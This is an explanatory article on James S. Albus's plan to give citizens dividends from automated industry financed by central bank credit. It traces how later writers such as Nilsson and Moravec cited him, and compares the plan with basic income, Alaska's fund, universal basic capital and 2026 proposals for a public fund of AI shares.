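# James S. Albus's plan to share the income from automation, and its place in the basic income debate

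## What Albus proposed and how it was meant to work

Peoples' Capitalism is an economic plan under which every citizen would own part of the country's automated industry and live partly on its profits. James S. Albus (1935–2011), an American engineer who spent most of his career building robots for the US government, set it out in a 1976 book, *Peoples' Capitalism: The Economics of the Robot Revolution*, and was still revising it in the last years of his life. The plan is part of a larger debate about how people should get an income if machines do most of the work. The best-known proposal is universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test and no work requirement. Albus instead wanted people to receive dividends from capital bought with central bank credit.

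Albus came to economics from engineering, and he was trying to build the kind of factory without workers that he wrote about. After degrees in physics and electrical engineering and sixteen years at NASA, he moved in 1973 to the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology), where he founded the robotics division and stayed until 2008. *A Computational Theory of Mind*, his undated account of his career, describes a 1971 theory of how the cerebellum works and a control system around which the Bureau organized an $80 million experimental factory in the 1980s.

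### The premise: income is the problem, not work

Albus did not think that machines would use up the supply of work. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, commissioned a background paper from him on robots and productivity. "There is not a fixed amount of work!" he wrote in the paper, which appeared in the office's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). He argued that cities needed rebuilding, the environment needed cleaning up, and anyone who could meet a payroll could create a job. Making things that sell at a profit at the going price was harder, he thought. He took the inflation of the time as proof that buyers already wanted more than the factories could supply.

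If robots do most of the jobs, people no longer earn the wages they need to buy what the factories make. In the near term, Albus expected the robot industry itself to provide enough work to make up for the lost jobs. A robot cost $30,000 to $80,000 by the time it was running, which he estimated meant two to four person-years of work. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the work of building a robot happens once and the robot then does someone's job for years. Albus partly conceded this, acknowledging that the new work would offset the lost jobs only as long as the robot market kept growing at about 35% a year.

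For the longer term, Albus wanted retraining, then a shorter working week of 30 hours, then 20, and perhaps 10. To make the short week affordable, he wanted more people to own the machines. He argued in the Office of Technology Assessment paper that if everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, everyone would be financially independent with or without a job. His suggestions for widening ownership included employee stock ownership plans, individuals who own robots and run them as a business, and "semi-public mutual fund ownership plans".

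In 1983 Albus still wrote that there was no evidence that fast productivity growth destroys jobs. But by the end of his life, in *Path to a Better World* (Albus, 2011), he expected capital to replace labor as the main factor in production, unemployment to grow, and wages to face steady downward pressure. He pointed out that companies do not exist to employ people, and that an owner who can run a plant without workers will do so.

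This change falls short of a reversal. The gloomy 2011 forecast was for an economy in which a small group still owned nearly everything, and Albus thought his plan would keep unemployment low. The 1982 paper had also already described a future in which all work could be voluntary. But the purpose of the dividend did change. In the early 1980s it was partly meant to win over voters, who he believed doubted that automation would bring them any money. In 2011 it was meant to make up for the fall he expected in wages.

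### The National Mutual Fund

The earlier plan was also meant to address a shortage of capital. Albus told the Office of Technology Assessment that converting American industry to robots would take several decades and many hundreds of billions of dollars. Private investors would not commit that much money, because the payoff was distant and the firm that paid for the research might not be able to keep the results to itself. A large public investor could speed up the conversion, and the public could then collect the profits.

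That investor was to be the National Mutual Fund, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson also described in a 1984 article. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would create credit and lend it to the fund. The fund would invest the money in private industry, which would spend it on new plant and equipment. As the new plant earned profits, the fund would use its share to repay the Federal Reserve with interest and pay the rest as an equal dividend to every adult citizen.

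No step in this chain requires a tax or requires people to own anything beforehand. But the fund would be spending new money. Albus had in mind about $300 billion a year, which would have doubled the 1980 rate of investment in plant and equipment. On its own, that spending would very likely have pushed prices up.

So Albus added a second mechanism, mandatory savings. Employers would withhold part of each worker's pay, and the government would convert it into interest-bearing bonds that the worker could cash after five years. Using the feedback principle of control engineering, the government would adjust the share withheld each month, raising it when inflation indicators rose, so that people had less to spend, and lowering it when inflation eased.

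### From one common fund to individual holdings

In the 2011 book, Albus keeps both halves of the plan but changes who does the investing. Under the Personal Investment Program, the Federal Reserve issues credit to local banks, which lend it to ordinary citizens, who invest it in approved funds. Profits first repay the loans and then go to the citizens as dividends. A parallel Personal Savings Program withholds income through payroll deductions, taking little from low earners and more from high earners, and a formula resets the deductions every month.

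In a later summary of the plan, Albus proposed about $6,000 a year in credit for each person in the country, again enough to double the national rate of investment. The loans would run for 30 years, with the purchased shares as collateral, and a fee of about 3% a year on the outstanding balance would pay for insurance against default. The summary cites a 2004 book for one way of running the loans, so Albus probably moved to individual holdings in the 2000s. He may have been thinking about them earlier, since his 1982 list included both individual owners and a semi-public fund. The book's later edition, *Capital Homesteading for Every Citizen* (2012), from the Center for Economic and Social Justice, lists among its goals private growth tied to wider ownership and an end to the Federal Reserve's financing of government debt. Lending citizens money to buy shares also resembles the ideas of Louis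 Kelso, the lawyer who promoted employee stock ownership.

Albus did not completely abandon the older idea of a common fund. He ends the account of his career by describing public investment in profitable enterprises that would pay dividends "on an equal per capita basis", and then refers the reader to the 1976 book. He seems to have treated the common fund and the individual accounts as two ways to achieve the same goal.

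The single fund and the individual accounts differ in who controls the shares. With a single fund, its managers choose the companies and each citizen receives a payment. With individual accounts, each citizen chooses among approved funds, whose managers choose the companies. Dividends would also no longer be equal, since two people who start with the same credit and choose different funds will end up with different incomes.

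It is less clear how much choice citizens would have. Albus wrote of an "opportunity to become a capitalist", which sounds voluntary. BlueInk Review's 2013 review of *Path to a Better World* describes a plan in which people must invest the credit, choosing from a list much as they do in a 401(k), the standard American workplace pension account. A compulsory program would reach everyone, including the people least likely to borrow money to buy shares, but it would also oblige them to carry the debt.

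### What the dividend might have come to

The figures in this example are illustrative, because no payment schedule for the National Mutual Fund is at hand. Suppose the fund invests $300 billion every year, earns 10% on it, pays 5% interest to the Federal Reserve, and shares the difference among 160 million adults, roughly the number in the United States in 1980. After one year the surplus is 5% of $300 billion, or $15 billion, which comes to about $94 each. After ten years the fund has $3 trillion invested, and the dividend is about $940 each.

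These amounts leave out repayment of principal. The table adds it, using the 30-year term from Albus's later summary, and then adds the 3% insurance fee.

| What the fund pays on its loans | Dividend per adult after one year | After ten years | Return at which the first dividend vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% interest only | $94 | $940 | 5% |
| Interest and principal, in level payments over 30 years | $66 | $655 | 6.5% |
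| The same, plus a 3% yearly fee on the balance | $9 | $136 | 9.5% |

The dividend is the narrow gap between what the capital earns and what the credit costs. If the return falls to 5%, interest alone uses up the whole return. American interest rates were well above 5% around 1980, so even the top row holds only if the Federal Reserve lends to the fund on special terms.

The table also shows why Albus spoke of three or four decades. While a loan is running, most of the profit goes to the lender. After 30 years, the public owns the first $300 billion of capital free of debt, and it yields about $188 per adult every year, twice what it yielded when the fund paid only interest. After 40 years on these assumptions, without the fee, the dividend reaches about $3,800 in 1980 dollars, a significant supplement to a wage but not a replacement for one.

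Albus's projection was far higher, at more than $50,000 a year in investment income for every adult by 2050. A flat credit of $6,000 a year would buy $240,000 of assets over forty years, and 10% of that is only $24,000 a year, even with every loan paid off. The projection therefore requires the credit itself to grow. Albus did expect the economy to grow by 6% to 8% a year, at least twice the American post-war average. A credit growing at 7% a year would double about every ten years, so the later installments would be many times the first. The projection thus depends on whether doubling investment can produce such rapid growth.

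A standard objection is that as a country accumulates machines, each additional one tends to add less, because there are only so many workers to run them. Albus's technical forecast in the 1982 Office of Technology Assessment paper offers a reply. He expected automatic factories to make the parts for more automatic factories, so that the cost of equipment would fall exponentially, as the cost of computing had for thirty years. If machines could run without workers, a labor shortage would not limit their return.

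But the same forecast is a problem for the dividend. Albus thought that goods from such factories might one day cost only slightly more than their raw materials and energy. If anyone can build a cheap factory, competition pushes prices down towards that cost and erodes the factory owner's profit. The public would still gain a great deal from low prices, but not much from dividends, unless the funds also owned the mines and power stations.

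### Does the new money cause inflation?

Builders and machine makers spend the new credit at once, while the factory may not deliver any goods for years. In the meantime, more money is spent on the same supply of goods, which pushes up prices. Albus accepted this and proposed mandatory savings to counter it. He thought them better than the usual remedy of raising interest rates, because a payroll deduction reduces spending faster and the Federal Reserve could then devote itself to investment.

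The reply is sound for the kind of inflation it addresses. Albus claimed that the savings program would prevent short-term demand-pull inflation, which arises when buyers want more than sellers can supply. But some inflation starts with rising costs. When the price of oil jumps, as it did twice in the 1970s, the price index rises while households are already cutting back, and a formula tied to the index would take still more out of their pay.

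The program would also withhold the most pay from high earners, who save anyway. Many of them could keep spending as before and put less into their own accounts, and then the program would barely reduce demand.

If the government withholds $300 billion each year, then from the sixth year on the bonds fall due and it has to pay back $300 billion a year plus interest. The program then no longer reduces spending on balance. To keep reducing spending by the same amount, the government would have to withhold more than twice as much. The new plants are producing by then, which helps Albus's case, but they are also paying wages and profits that people spend. Loan repayments to the Federal Reserve do drain money from the economy, but slowly, because the loans run for 30 years.

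### Would the fund invest badly, or politically?

A fund with $300 billion a year would have matched all of the country's existing investment in plant and equipment. Politicians would certainly have wanted a say in which states got the factories. The common fund offers only partial protection against this pressure. It has to repay its loans from its profits, so bad choices leave no dividend to pay out, though perhaps not until years after the decision.

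The Personal Investment Program is a better reply. Citizens choose the funds, so no official decides which factory gets the money. In Albus's later summary, banks approve investments by the ordinary standards of investment banking, and established mutual funds are one example of what they could approve. Someone still decides which investments qualify, but a list of broad funds is harder to abuse than a single budget.

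The plan offers less protection against ordinary bad investments. Each citizen would buy shares entirely with borrowed money, secured only by the shares themselves. A 3% insurance fee can cover scattered failures. But share prices tend to fall together, so in a crash the collateral would lose its value just as borrowers began to default. The insurance pool would then have to cover the losses, and if it ran out, presumably the government would.

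In the same volume as Albus's 1982 paper, Bela Gold, an industrial economist at Case Western Reserve University, reported to the Office of Technology Assessment that in more than 25 years of research the economic effects of major new technologies had almost always fallen far short of expectations. Such a shortfall would be a serious problem for Albus's plan, because the dividend disappears when the return drops from 10% to 5%. Gold was describing firms that adopted one innovation at a time, and a machine that can do nearly any job might be an exception, but the plan would have required borrowing on the assumption that it would be.

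### Is compulsory saving a tax?

In the short run, the required savings would feel like a tax. If they had to match the whole $300 billion, the government would withhold an average of $1,875 per adult in the first year, and the fund would pay each adult a dividend of $94.

Albus answers this through the terms of the bonds. Savers still own the money, earn the market rate of interest and get it back after five years, and low earners would have little withheld. This is a fair answer over a working life, because a tax is not returned with interest. It is less convincing for a family that has to borrow before the bonds mature, because a lender will usually charge more interest than the bonds pay.

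The harder problem is political. For the first five years, which would include at least one presidential election, people would see deductions, small dividends and no bonds coming due. Because the formula follows inflation, the deductions would also be largest when prices were rising fastest.

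## Who has cited Albus, and what that shows about his influence

No government ever tried Albus's plan, so any influence it had must appear in what other people wrote. Three claims are easy to confuse: that Albus had the idea early, that later plans resemble his, and that later authors took ideas from him. The first can be checked from dates, and the second by comparing how the plans work. The third is much harder to establish because it requires evidence that later authors knew his work, such as a citation, an acknowledgment, or a detail so unusual that two people are unlikely to have invented it separately.

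### Nilsson's article of 1984

The strongest evidence of Albus's influence comes from Nils Nilsson, then at SRI International, a research institute in California. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people should welcome this because most of them would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He thanked Albus, quoted him, and described the National Mutual Fund alongside a plan for wide share ownership that the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler had published in 1958. Nilsson evidently thought that other AI researchers should know about the fund.

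He probably did not need Albus to see the problem, though, since his argument starts from what AI can do. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, but a machine that can do mental work can take many of the new jobs as well, so labor's share of income shrinks. Nilsson was still making the point about jobs some three decades later in *The Future of Work*. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 70 of it in wages. If automation doubles output to 200 and cuts labor's share to 30%, wages fall to 60, while the income of the people who own the machines rises from 30 to 140.

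Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, objected on grounds of comparative advantage. By this principle, someone who is worse at everything can still be worth employing, as long as they are less bad at some things than at others. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 parts or write 50 reports, and a person can make one part or write two reports. If the person spends the hour writing two reports, the machine is free for 1/25 of an hour, enough to make four more parts, whereas the person could have made only one. So the person still has useful work to do.

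The problem is the wage, because no employer will pay more for the two reports than the cost of the machine time they save, which is 40 cents if machine time costs $10 an hour. Comparative advantage shows that people could still find jobs, but not that those jobs would pay enough to live on, which was Nilsson's main worry. In a later exchange with readers, he said that he did not see unemployment as a problem in itself, and that the real problems were the distribution of income and the rewarding use of time.

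Robert Solow, an economist best known for his theory of growth, doubted Nilsson's premises. The 40-cent wage follows only if machines are plentiful and can do nearly every task. If machine time stays scarce, or if customers insist on a human nurse or teacher, wages can hold up quite well. This doubt affects Albus's plan less than Nilsson's forecast, because people would welcome a dividend from profitable factories even if jobs remained plentiful.

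### What Nilsson's readers said

*AI Magazine* printed five letters about the article in its Winter 1985 issue, along with Nilsson's replies. Only one, by Jim Kornell of the General Research Corporation, mentions Albus by name. Kornell responded to a passage in which Nilsson quoted Albus with approval. Albus had written that military conflict was inevitable unless growing populations became richer through better industrial productivity.

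Kornell agreed that spreading affluence was urgent, but thought it critical that people in poor countries control its source. His example of a good use of AI was cheap expert medical software, which Kenyan doctors could adapt to local conditions without depending on the country that supplied it. Nilsson replied that he heartily agreed with everything Kornell said.

Christopher Dungan, of the University of South Florida, was more skeptical. He could not see how poor countries would benefit unless someone delivered AI to them as capital and technical knowledge. He wrote that a century of rising productivity in rich countries had not noticeably reduced poverty elsewhere. Dungan was writing about Nilsson's article in general, but his point is a problem for Albus's plan. The National Mutual Fund had no way of paying anyone in Kenya, so even a successful fund would have done little directly about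 the conflicts that Albus hoped to prevent. In the account of his career, Albus still predicts that public dividends will remove the main source of tribal, national and religious conflict.

David Drager, of the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether "a few shares of IBM stock" would make up for losing a skilled union job. They would not in the plan's early years, when the dividend would be very small. The fund would also pay everyone equally, even though some people lose their whole wage to automation and most lose nothing.

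Nilsson answered by imagining a factory where the workers vote on automation. If their only choices are to automate and lose their income or to keep their dull jobs, they will vote against the machines. He wanted to offer them a third choice, in which the factory automates and the extra output gives them an income they don't have to work for. This is close to Albus's argument from the early 1980s that people would accept automation if they expected a share of the money. But the offer works only if the income is available when the jobs disappear, and a fund that starts from nothing takes decades to provide that income.

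In one of the letters, Joop Schopman, of the University of Utrecht, arguably makes an unintended point in Albus's favor. He expected the owners of fully automated factories to leave for countries with lower taxes, after which the government would run out of money. This is a serious objection to an income paid out of national taxes, but a weaker one to a fund that owns shares, because a shareholder can still collect dividends after the company moves abroad.

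### Kelso came first

Nilsson cited Albus alongside Kelso and Adler, whose earlier work does not support Albus's claim to originality. Kelso and Adler published *The Capitalist Manifesto* in 1958, eighteen years before *Peoples' Capitalism*. They argued that machines were doing a growing share of the work and that ordinary people therefore needed to own some of them. In a 1961 sequel, *The New Capitalists*, they proposed that people without savings buy new shares with insured loans and repay the loans from the earnings. The idea that citizens could buy capital on credit and pay for it from its profits was therefore in print before Albus wrote anything on economics.

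His diagnosis was not new either. Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, recalls a letter that 34 intellectuals sent to President Johnson in March 1964. They warned that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and asked for an adequate income for everyone as a right.

The two remaining parts of the plan are more likely to be Albus's own. One is the single public fund with its equal dividend, which differs from Kelso's proposal that people hold their shares individually. The other is mandatory savings.

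Kelso's followers have continued to develop his plan, and their version is very close to what Albus proposed at the end of his life. *Overview of the Economic Democracy Act*, from the Center for Economic and Social Justice (CESJ), describes the current version of a bill that CESJ used to call the Capital Homestead Act. Under the bill, the Federal Reserve would create new money and supply it through local banks. Every citizen would receive an equal yearly allotment of insured credit, use it to buy newly issued shares, and repay the loan from the companies' pre-tax profits. CESJ suggests a first target of $150,000 in assets per citizen over 20 years, or $7,500 a year, which is similar to the $6,000 a year that Albus had in mind.

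The two plans differ most on inflation. Albus designed mandatory savings to prevent it, while CESJ expects none because productive assets would back the new money and the Federal Reserve would stop financing government debt. This seems too optimistic, since money would still be spent on a factory before the factory produced any goods. Albus understood this problem better, whatever the faults of his solution.

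CESJ's projections are about as hopeful as Albus's. Using growth estimates it describes as conservative, CESJ calculates that a child born today could own nearly $660,000 of capital by age 65, after receiving more than $2.6 million in after-tax dividends. Those dividends average $40,000 a year. If the holding grows evenly from zero, its average size is $330,000, so the after-tax dividends would have to average about 12% of it a year.

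CESJ should not be counted among the groups Albus influenced, because it credits Kelso with its economics and does not mention Albus in its overview. The only documented influence is on Albus, who cited a book from this movement. But in his short statement of Peoples' Capitalism, in the account of his career, he names nobody who had proposed anything similar.

### Moravec names Albus, then chooses taxes

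Nine years after Nilsson's article, another roboticist, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, gave Albus clear credit in *The Age of Robots* (1993). Moravec asks what happens when robots run the factories and people can earn money only by amusing one another. Money would pile up in the automated industries, because robots do not buy anything, and everyone else would run short. He points out that shareholders would avoid this shortage, because they keep their stake until they sell it, whereas workers can be replaced by something more efficient.

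He then writes that Albus suggested "giving all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries". People who squandered their stock could work for others, and the rest would live on the income.

Moravec knew of the idea but may not have known the plan well. He dates it to the early 1980s, although Albus's book came out in 1976. He describes several trusts, whereas Albus proposed one fund, and he mentions giving people stock but not Federal Reserve credit or mandatory savings. He may have been working from memory, from one of Albus's 1980s papers, or from Nilsson.

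Moravec also does not adopt Albus's plan. A few sentences later he proposes using Social Security, the American public pension system. The government would tax the robot industries, pay the money out as pensions, and keep lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. Citizens would own no part of the industries and would depend on outvoting the owners. Moravec sees a version of Schopman's problem here, since he expects communities that tax too heavily to drive the companies away, though he thinks they would learn to ask for less. Albus's fund would have been another answer to this problem, but Moravec had already set it aside.

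Moravec also suggested the tax in a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine. In an extract in Elon University's database of predictions, he says "We'll levy a tax on corporations" and predicts that everyone will get the money as lifetime Social Security. He does not mention Albus in the extract.

It is less certain that Moravec's 1999 book, *Robot*, credits Albus. Hughes quotes its passage on pensions, which follows the 1993 text almost word for word. The 1993 paragraph also included the sentences on Albus, so the book quite likely includes them too, but the quoted passage alone does not confirm this. A repeated credit would show that Moravec still remembered Albus, not that he had come to support the fund.

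### Brain and the unnamed "number of different people"

In *Robotic Freedom* (2003), Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, proposed paying every American $25,000 a year so that people could live decently after robots took their jobs. He listed sixteen possible sources of money, from oil royalties to advertisements on the backs of dollar bills. The eighth is a "National Mutual Fund" owned equally by all citizens. Albus used the same name, which suggests a possible link, but Brain says only that "a number of different people" have proposed such a fund and names none of them.

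Brain also considers cutting the working week to 30 hours, "then 20, then 10", the same sequence Albus suggested in his paper for the Office of Technology Assessment. Together with the shared name "national mutual fund", this makes it somewhat more likely that Brain had come across Albus's ideas, perhaps at second hand. But both matches could be coincidences. Anyone shortening a 40-hour week in steps might choose those round numbers, and "national mutual fund" is a fairly obvious name for a mutual fund owned by the nation.

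Brain's method of filling the fund does not come from Albus. He suggests that every corporation give the fund some of its stock, for example 20%, when it is founded, and that existing companies do the same. Companies would also give up more shares whenever they retain earnings, on the theory that the money came from overcharging customers. Albus's fund was meant to borrow from the central bank to pay for new capital, whereas Brain's would take over part of the capital that already exists, leaving current shareholders with less. This makes his fund much closer to Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, which would also collect shares from companies, than to Albus's fund, whose name it carries.

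In September 2003, Hughes traced Brain's proposal through the 1964 letter back to the French revolutionary Condorcet and the utopian socialists Saint-Simon and Fourier, and noted that Moravec had reached the same conclusions. Hughes mentioned the national mutual fund but not Albus, even though Moravec had named Albus ten years earlier. The idea was evidently circulating without Albus's name by 2003.

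### How much does silence prove?

Citations show less about Albus's influence than one might think. Nilsson has the best-documented debt to Albus and had once thanked him in print. In *The Future of Work*, he lists "stock ownership by all citizens" among the possible answers to automation, meaning that people would own the machines and collect the dividends, but he mentions neither Albus nor Kelso. Brain's failure to name anyone is therefore weak evidence that he had never read Albus.

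The same caution applies to the newer proposals, including Altman's fund, the windfall clause for AI companies and universal basic capital. No citation of Albus has been found in any of them. Altman set out his fund in an online essay without a scholarly bibliography, so the absence of a citation there would mean little. It would mean more in a research report with a long reference list. The people who proposed these plans could have taken the idea of a public dividend from Alaska, which has paid its residents one from oil money since 1982, or the idea of wide share ownership from Kelso. The resemblance alone therefore gives very little reason to think that they drew on Albus.

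The two clear credits to Albus came from Nilsson in 1984 and Moravec in 1993, who both worked on intelligent machines. This is not surprising, because Albus was well known in robotics and his colleagues had more reason than most economists to read a book on the economics of robots. Albus did much of the later promotion himself. He published a paper on the plan in a business and economics anthology in 2007, and by 2010 he was making the case in *h+ Magazine*, which covered futurism and human enhancement.

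Albus reportedly described the impact of his economic ideas as "slight" in the curriculum vitae that he kept at NIST in the 2000s. He did not routinely play down his work, though. In the account of his career, he calls the theory of the cerebellum named after him and David Marr "one of the most widely accepted" and says that researchers regularly cite it.

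## How his dividend differs from basic income, sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital

Several better-known schemes are easy to confuse with Albus's plan because they would also pay the public a share of the country's wealth. They differ from it and from one another in where the money comes from, who owns the assets, whether a citizen can sell them, and whether the payment is guaranteed.

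Under the National Mutual Fund, citizens would hold only a right to the dividend, so they would have nothing to sell. Under the Personal Investment Program, they would own their shares and could presumably sell them after repaying the loan. Neither version guarantees any payment.

### Basic income

A universal basic income has no means test or work requirement. It must be paid regularly rather than as one lump sum, in cash rather than vouchers, and to individuals rather than households. It can be any amount, and the money can come from any source, including profits from a public fund.

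The National Mutual Fund's dividend nearly meets this definition, since every adult citizen would have received it unconditionally. But it would have varied with the fund's profits and had no guaranteed minimum, so in some years people might have received nothing. Dividends from the Personal Investment Program are further from a basic income, because they would also depend on which funds each person chose.

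The difference matters most in a year of heavy losses. In the earlier example, a fund that has borrowed and invested $3 trillion pays 5% interest, and in a normal year it earns 10% and pays each adult $940. If it loses 10% instead, it is down $300 billion and still owes $150 billion in interest, so it pays no dividend. If returns then go back to 10%, the fund needs about four more years without dividends before those holdings are worth as much as the debt again. A basic income of $940 would still arrive in full every year, but the government would have to raise the $150 billion for it by taxing or borrowing, at a time when its tax revenue was probably falling too.

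The best argument for a guaranteed payment is that rent and groceries cost about the same in a bad year as in a good one. Profits tend to fall in recessions, when more people are out of work, so a dividend would shrink when people needed it most.

Ownership does better when the shock is automation. If machines replace workers and profits rise as a result, a dividend rises automatically as wages fall, whereas a basic income stays the same until the legislature votes to raise it. Legislatures can also cut a basic income, but they would find it harder to take away shares that people own in their own names.

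A guarantee is also expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. The net cost would be lower, since many people would pay back some or all of their payments in higher taxes, but the government would still have to raise those taxes.

A government could combine the two by guaranteeing a minimum and topping up the dividend in years when it fell short. In the example, a $500 minimum would cost $80 billion in a year when the fund paid nothing. Covering that would require the taxes that Albus designed his plan to avoid.

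### Alaska pays from money it already has

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually financed by resource revenue or by budget and trade surpluses. The best working example of one that pays citizens is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. It began with a deposit of $734,000 and now holds $91.9 billion, after returning 12.42% in its latest financial year, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Norway's much larger oil fund pays no personal dividend, and the government spends part of the return through its ordinary budget.

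In October 2026, Alaska began paying nearly 600,000 residents a dividend of $1,000 each, plus a separate $200 for energy costs. The legislature set the amount in a bill, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), which draws on an announcement from the governor's office. The dividend was the same as in 2025, even though the fund had a good year.

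Only a small part of the money from Alaska's fund goes to dividends. The fund sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue, and a $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs about a sixth of that $3.8 billion. If the state had paid out the whole amount, each recipient would have received more than $6,000, but the state would have had to find another way to pay for its services. The National Mutual Fund could face the same problem, because a legislature that is short of money can keep a public fund's profits without selling any shares.

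Even a reduced dividend is significant for most families. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues against cutting the dividend to fund the government and notes that most Americans have little investment income. In 2024, the middle fifth of US households by income averaged about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, compared with about $10,200 for the top fifth. An Alaskan family of four gets $4,000 from the dividend, because children also qualify.

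Alaska invested money it had already earned, whereas Albus wanted to invest borrowed money. Suppose a saver and a borrower each put $100 into the same shares, and the borrower pays 5% interest. If the shares return 10%, the saver makes $10 and the borrower makes $5. If they return 5%, the saver makes $5 and the borrower breaks even. If they lose 10%, the saver loses $10 and the borrower loses $15.

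Borrowing can build a fund faster than saving oil revenue. Alaska made its first deposit in 1977, and its fund has taken almost fifty years to reach $91.9 billion, while Albus's fund would have invested $300 billion in its first year. Without borrowing, a country with no spare oil money might wait a very long time. Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people, and matching that across the United States would take about $42 trillion. The federal government runs a deficit, so it would probably have to borrow to create its own fund unless it raised taxes or cut spending.

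Borrowing also makes it harder to keep the dividend steady. Alaska limits its yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five recent years, so a good year builds up a reserve for bad ones. Albus's fund would have paid out whatever remained after servicing its loans. It could have held some back, but that would have further reduced early dividends that were already going to be tiny.

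### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in income-producing assets, whereas basic income gives only cash. Its best-known advocate is the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. *Universal Basic Capital*, by the institute's founders, Berggruen and Gardels, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality rises when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equity, so they receive most of that return. Berggruen and Gardels expect even more income to go to the owners of capital as AI replaces labor.

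They object that basic income takes money from these owners after they have earned it without changing who owns the capital, so the government has to repeat this every year. They would rather give people assets at the start, which they call "pre-distribution". People would then receive the return on capital directly, and everyone would have a reason to want the economy to do well.

They go too far when they claim that basic income only replicates the inequality Piketty described. How fast a fortune grows depends on the return after tax, and a tax on capital income to pay for a basic income would lower that return. But the tax might have to be very high. If capital returns 5% and the economy grows by 2%, closing the gap would take a 60% tax on capital income.

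Berggruen and Gardels also criticize basic income as a handout that cannot replace the meaning and purpose people get from work. That criticism applies to a dividend too, since people don't work for it.

The more practical problem is where the first assets come from. Berggruen and Gardels want individual accounts within a wealth fund, and they admire Australia's compulsory pension savings, which have grown to nearly $4.2 trillion since 1992. But those savings come out of pay, so people who have lost their jobs can't build them up. Voluntary saving would not reach everyone either, since half of Americans in a survey they cite had less than $500 in savings.

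They therefore consider having the government or technology companies provide the first deposit. One option is a "data dividend", a tax on companies that profit from the public's data. Consultants estimated that a 1% tax on such revenue in California would have raised $434 million a year on 2021 figures, or about $11 for each of the state's 39 million people. Berggruen and Gardels expect that it would raise much more now. Using a tax to buy people's first shares is still redistribution, even if it is done only once.

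Albus's answer was to lend people the money. Berggruen and Gardels describe a small version of this, which advisers to the new US children's accounts have discussed. The government would lend each child $1,000, to be repaid without interest after 18 years. If the money grew by 7% a year, the child would have about $3,380, or $2,380 after repaying the loan. CESJ, the group that promotes Louis Kelso's ideas, also wants the credit to be interest-free, whereas Albus's borrowers would have paid interest.

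The National Mutual Fund is closer to a sovereign wealth fund than to universal basic capital, because it holds the shares in one pool and pays everyone the same dividend. Alaska does much the same, though with money from a different source. The Personal Investment Program is closer to universal basic capital, because each person owns what is in their own account and the amounts differ from person to person. Albus's two plans are financed the same way, which also sets them apart from most of the schemes Berggruen and Gardels discuss.

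### The American children's accounts

The United States has already enacted a limited form of universal basic capital. A July 2025 law created Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for children. They are open to all minors who are US citizens, and the government deposits $1,000 for those born between 2025 and 2028, according to Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026). Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and nobody can withdraw the money before the child turns 18.

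In October 2026, the government automatically opened accounts for the eligible children who did not yet have one, bringing the total to about 70 million. Cirrone (2026), in *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, explains that parents must still claim an account before the child can benefit from contributions. By December the accounts held more than $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That averages about $130 per account, but the money is very unevenly spread. A child born in 2024 does not get the government's $1,000, and a family with no money to spare cannot use the $5,000 allowance.

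Private donors are making up some of the difference, though a universal program cannot count on such gifts. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active account.

These accounts share Albus's goal of wider ownership but do little about his main worry. The money is invested in American shares, which the child can eventually sell, but the account pays no regular income in the meantime, and it offers nothing to a 50-year-old who loses a job to a machine this year.

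### Proposals for a public fund of AI shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most concrete American proposal for a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would give the fund half its shares as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions it considered harmful. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as cash to the public.

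*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates a first payment of more than $1,000 per person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The payments would use nearly all of that $350 billion, leaving almost nothing at first for the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises.

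The fund also probably would not have $350 billion to pay out. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own half of the companies' shares, they would have to pay out $700 billion in total for it to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not currently make a profit. If the companies paid out 1% of their value, each person would get about $200.

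The fund would own half of every company, so if the companies lost value, it would bear half the loss and the public's payment would shrink. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares.

The bill's one clear advantage over Albus's plan is that its fund would start out large and free of debt. But the fund would take existing shares, much as Sam Altman's American Equity Fund would, whereas Albus wanted to pay for new factories. The bill would also give companies a strong reason to keep their AI sales just under $200 million, because shareholders would lose half their stake once sales reached that amount.

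Affected companies might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

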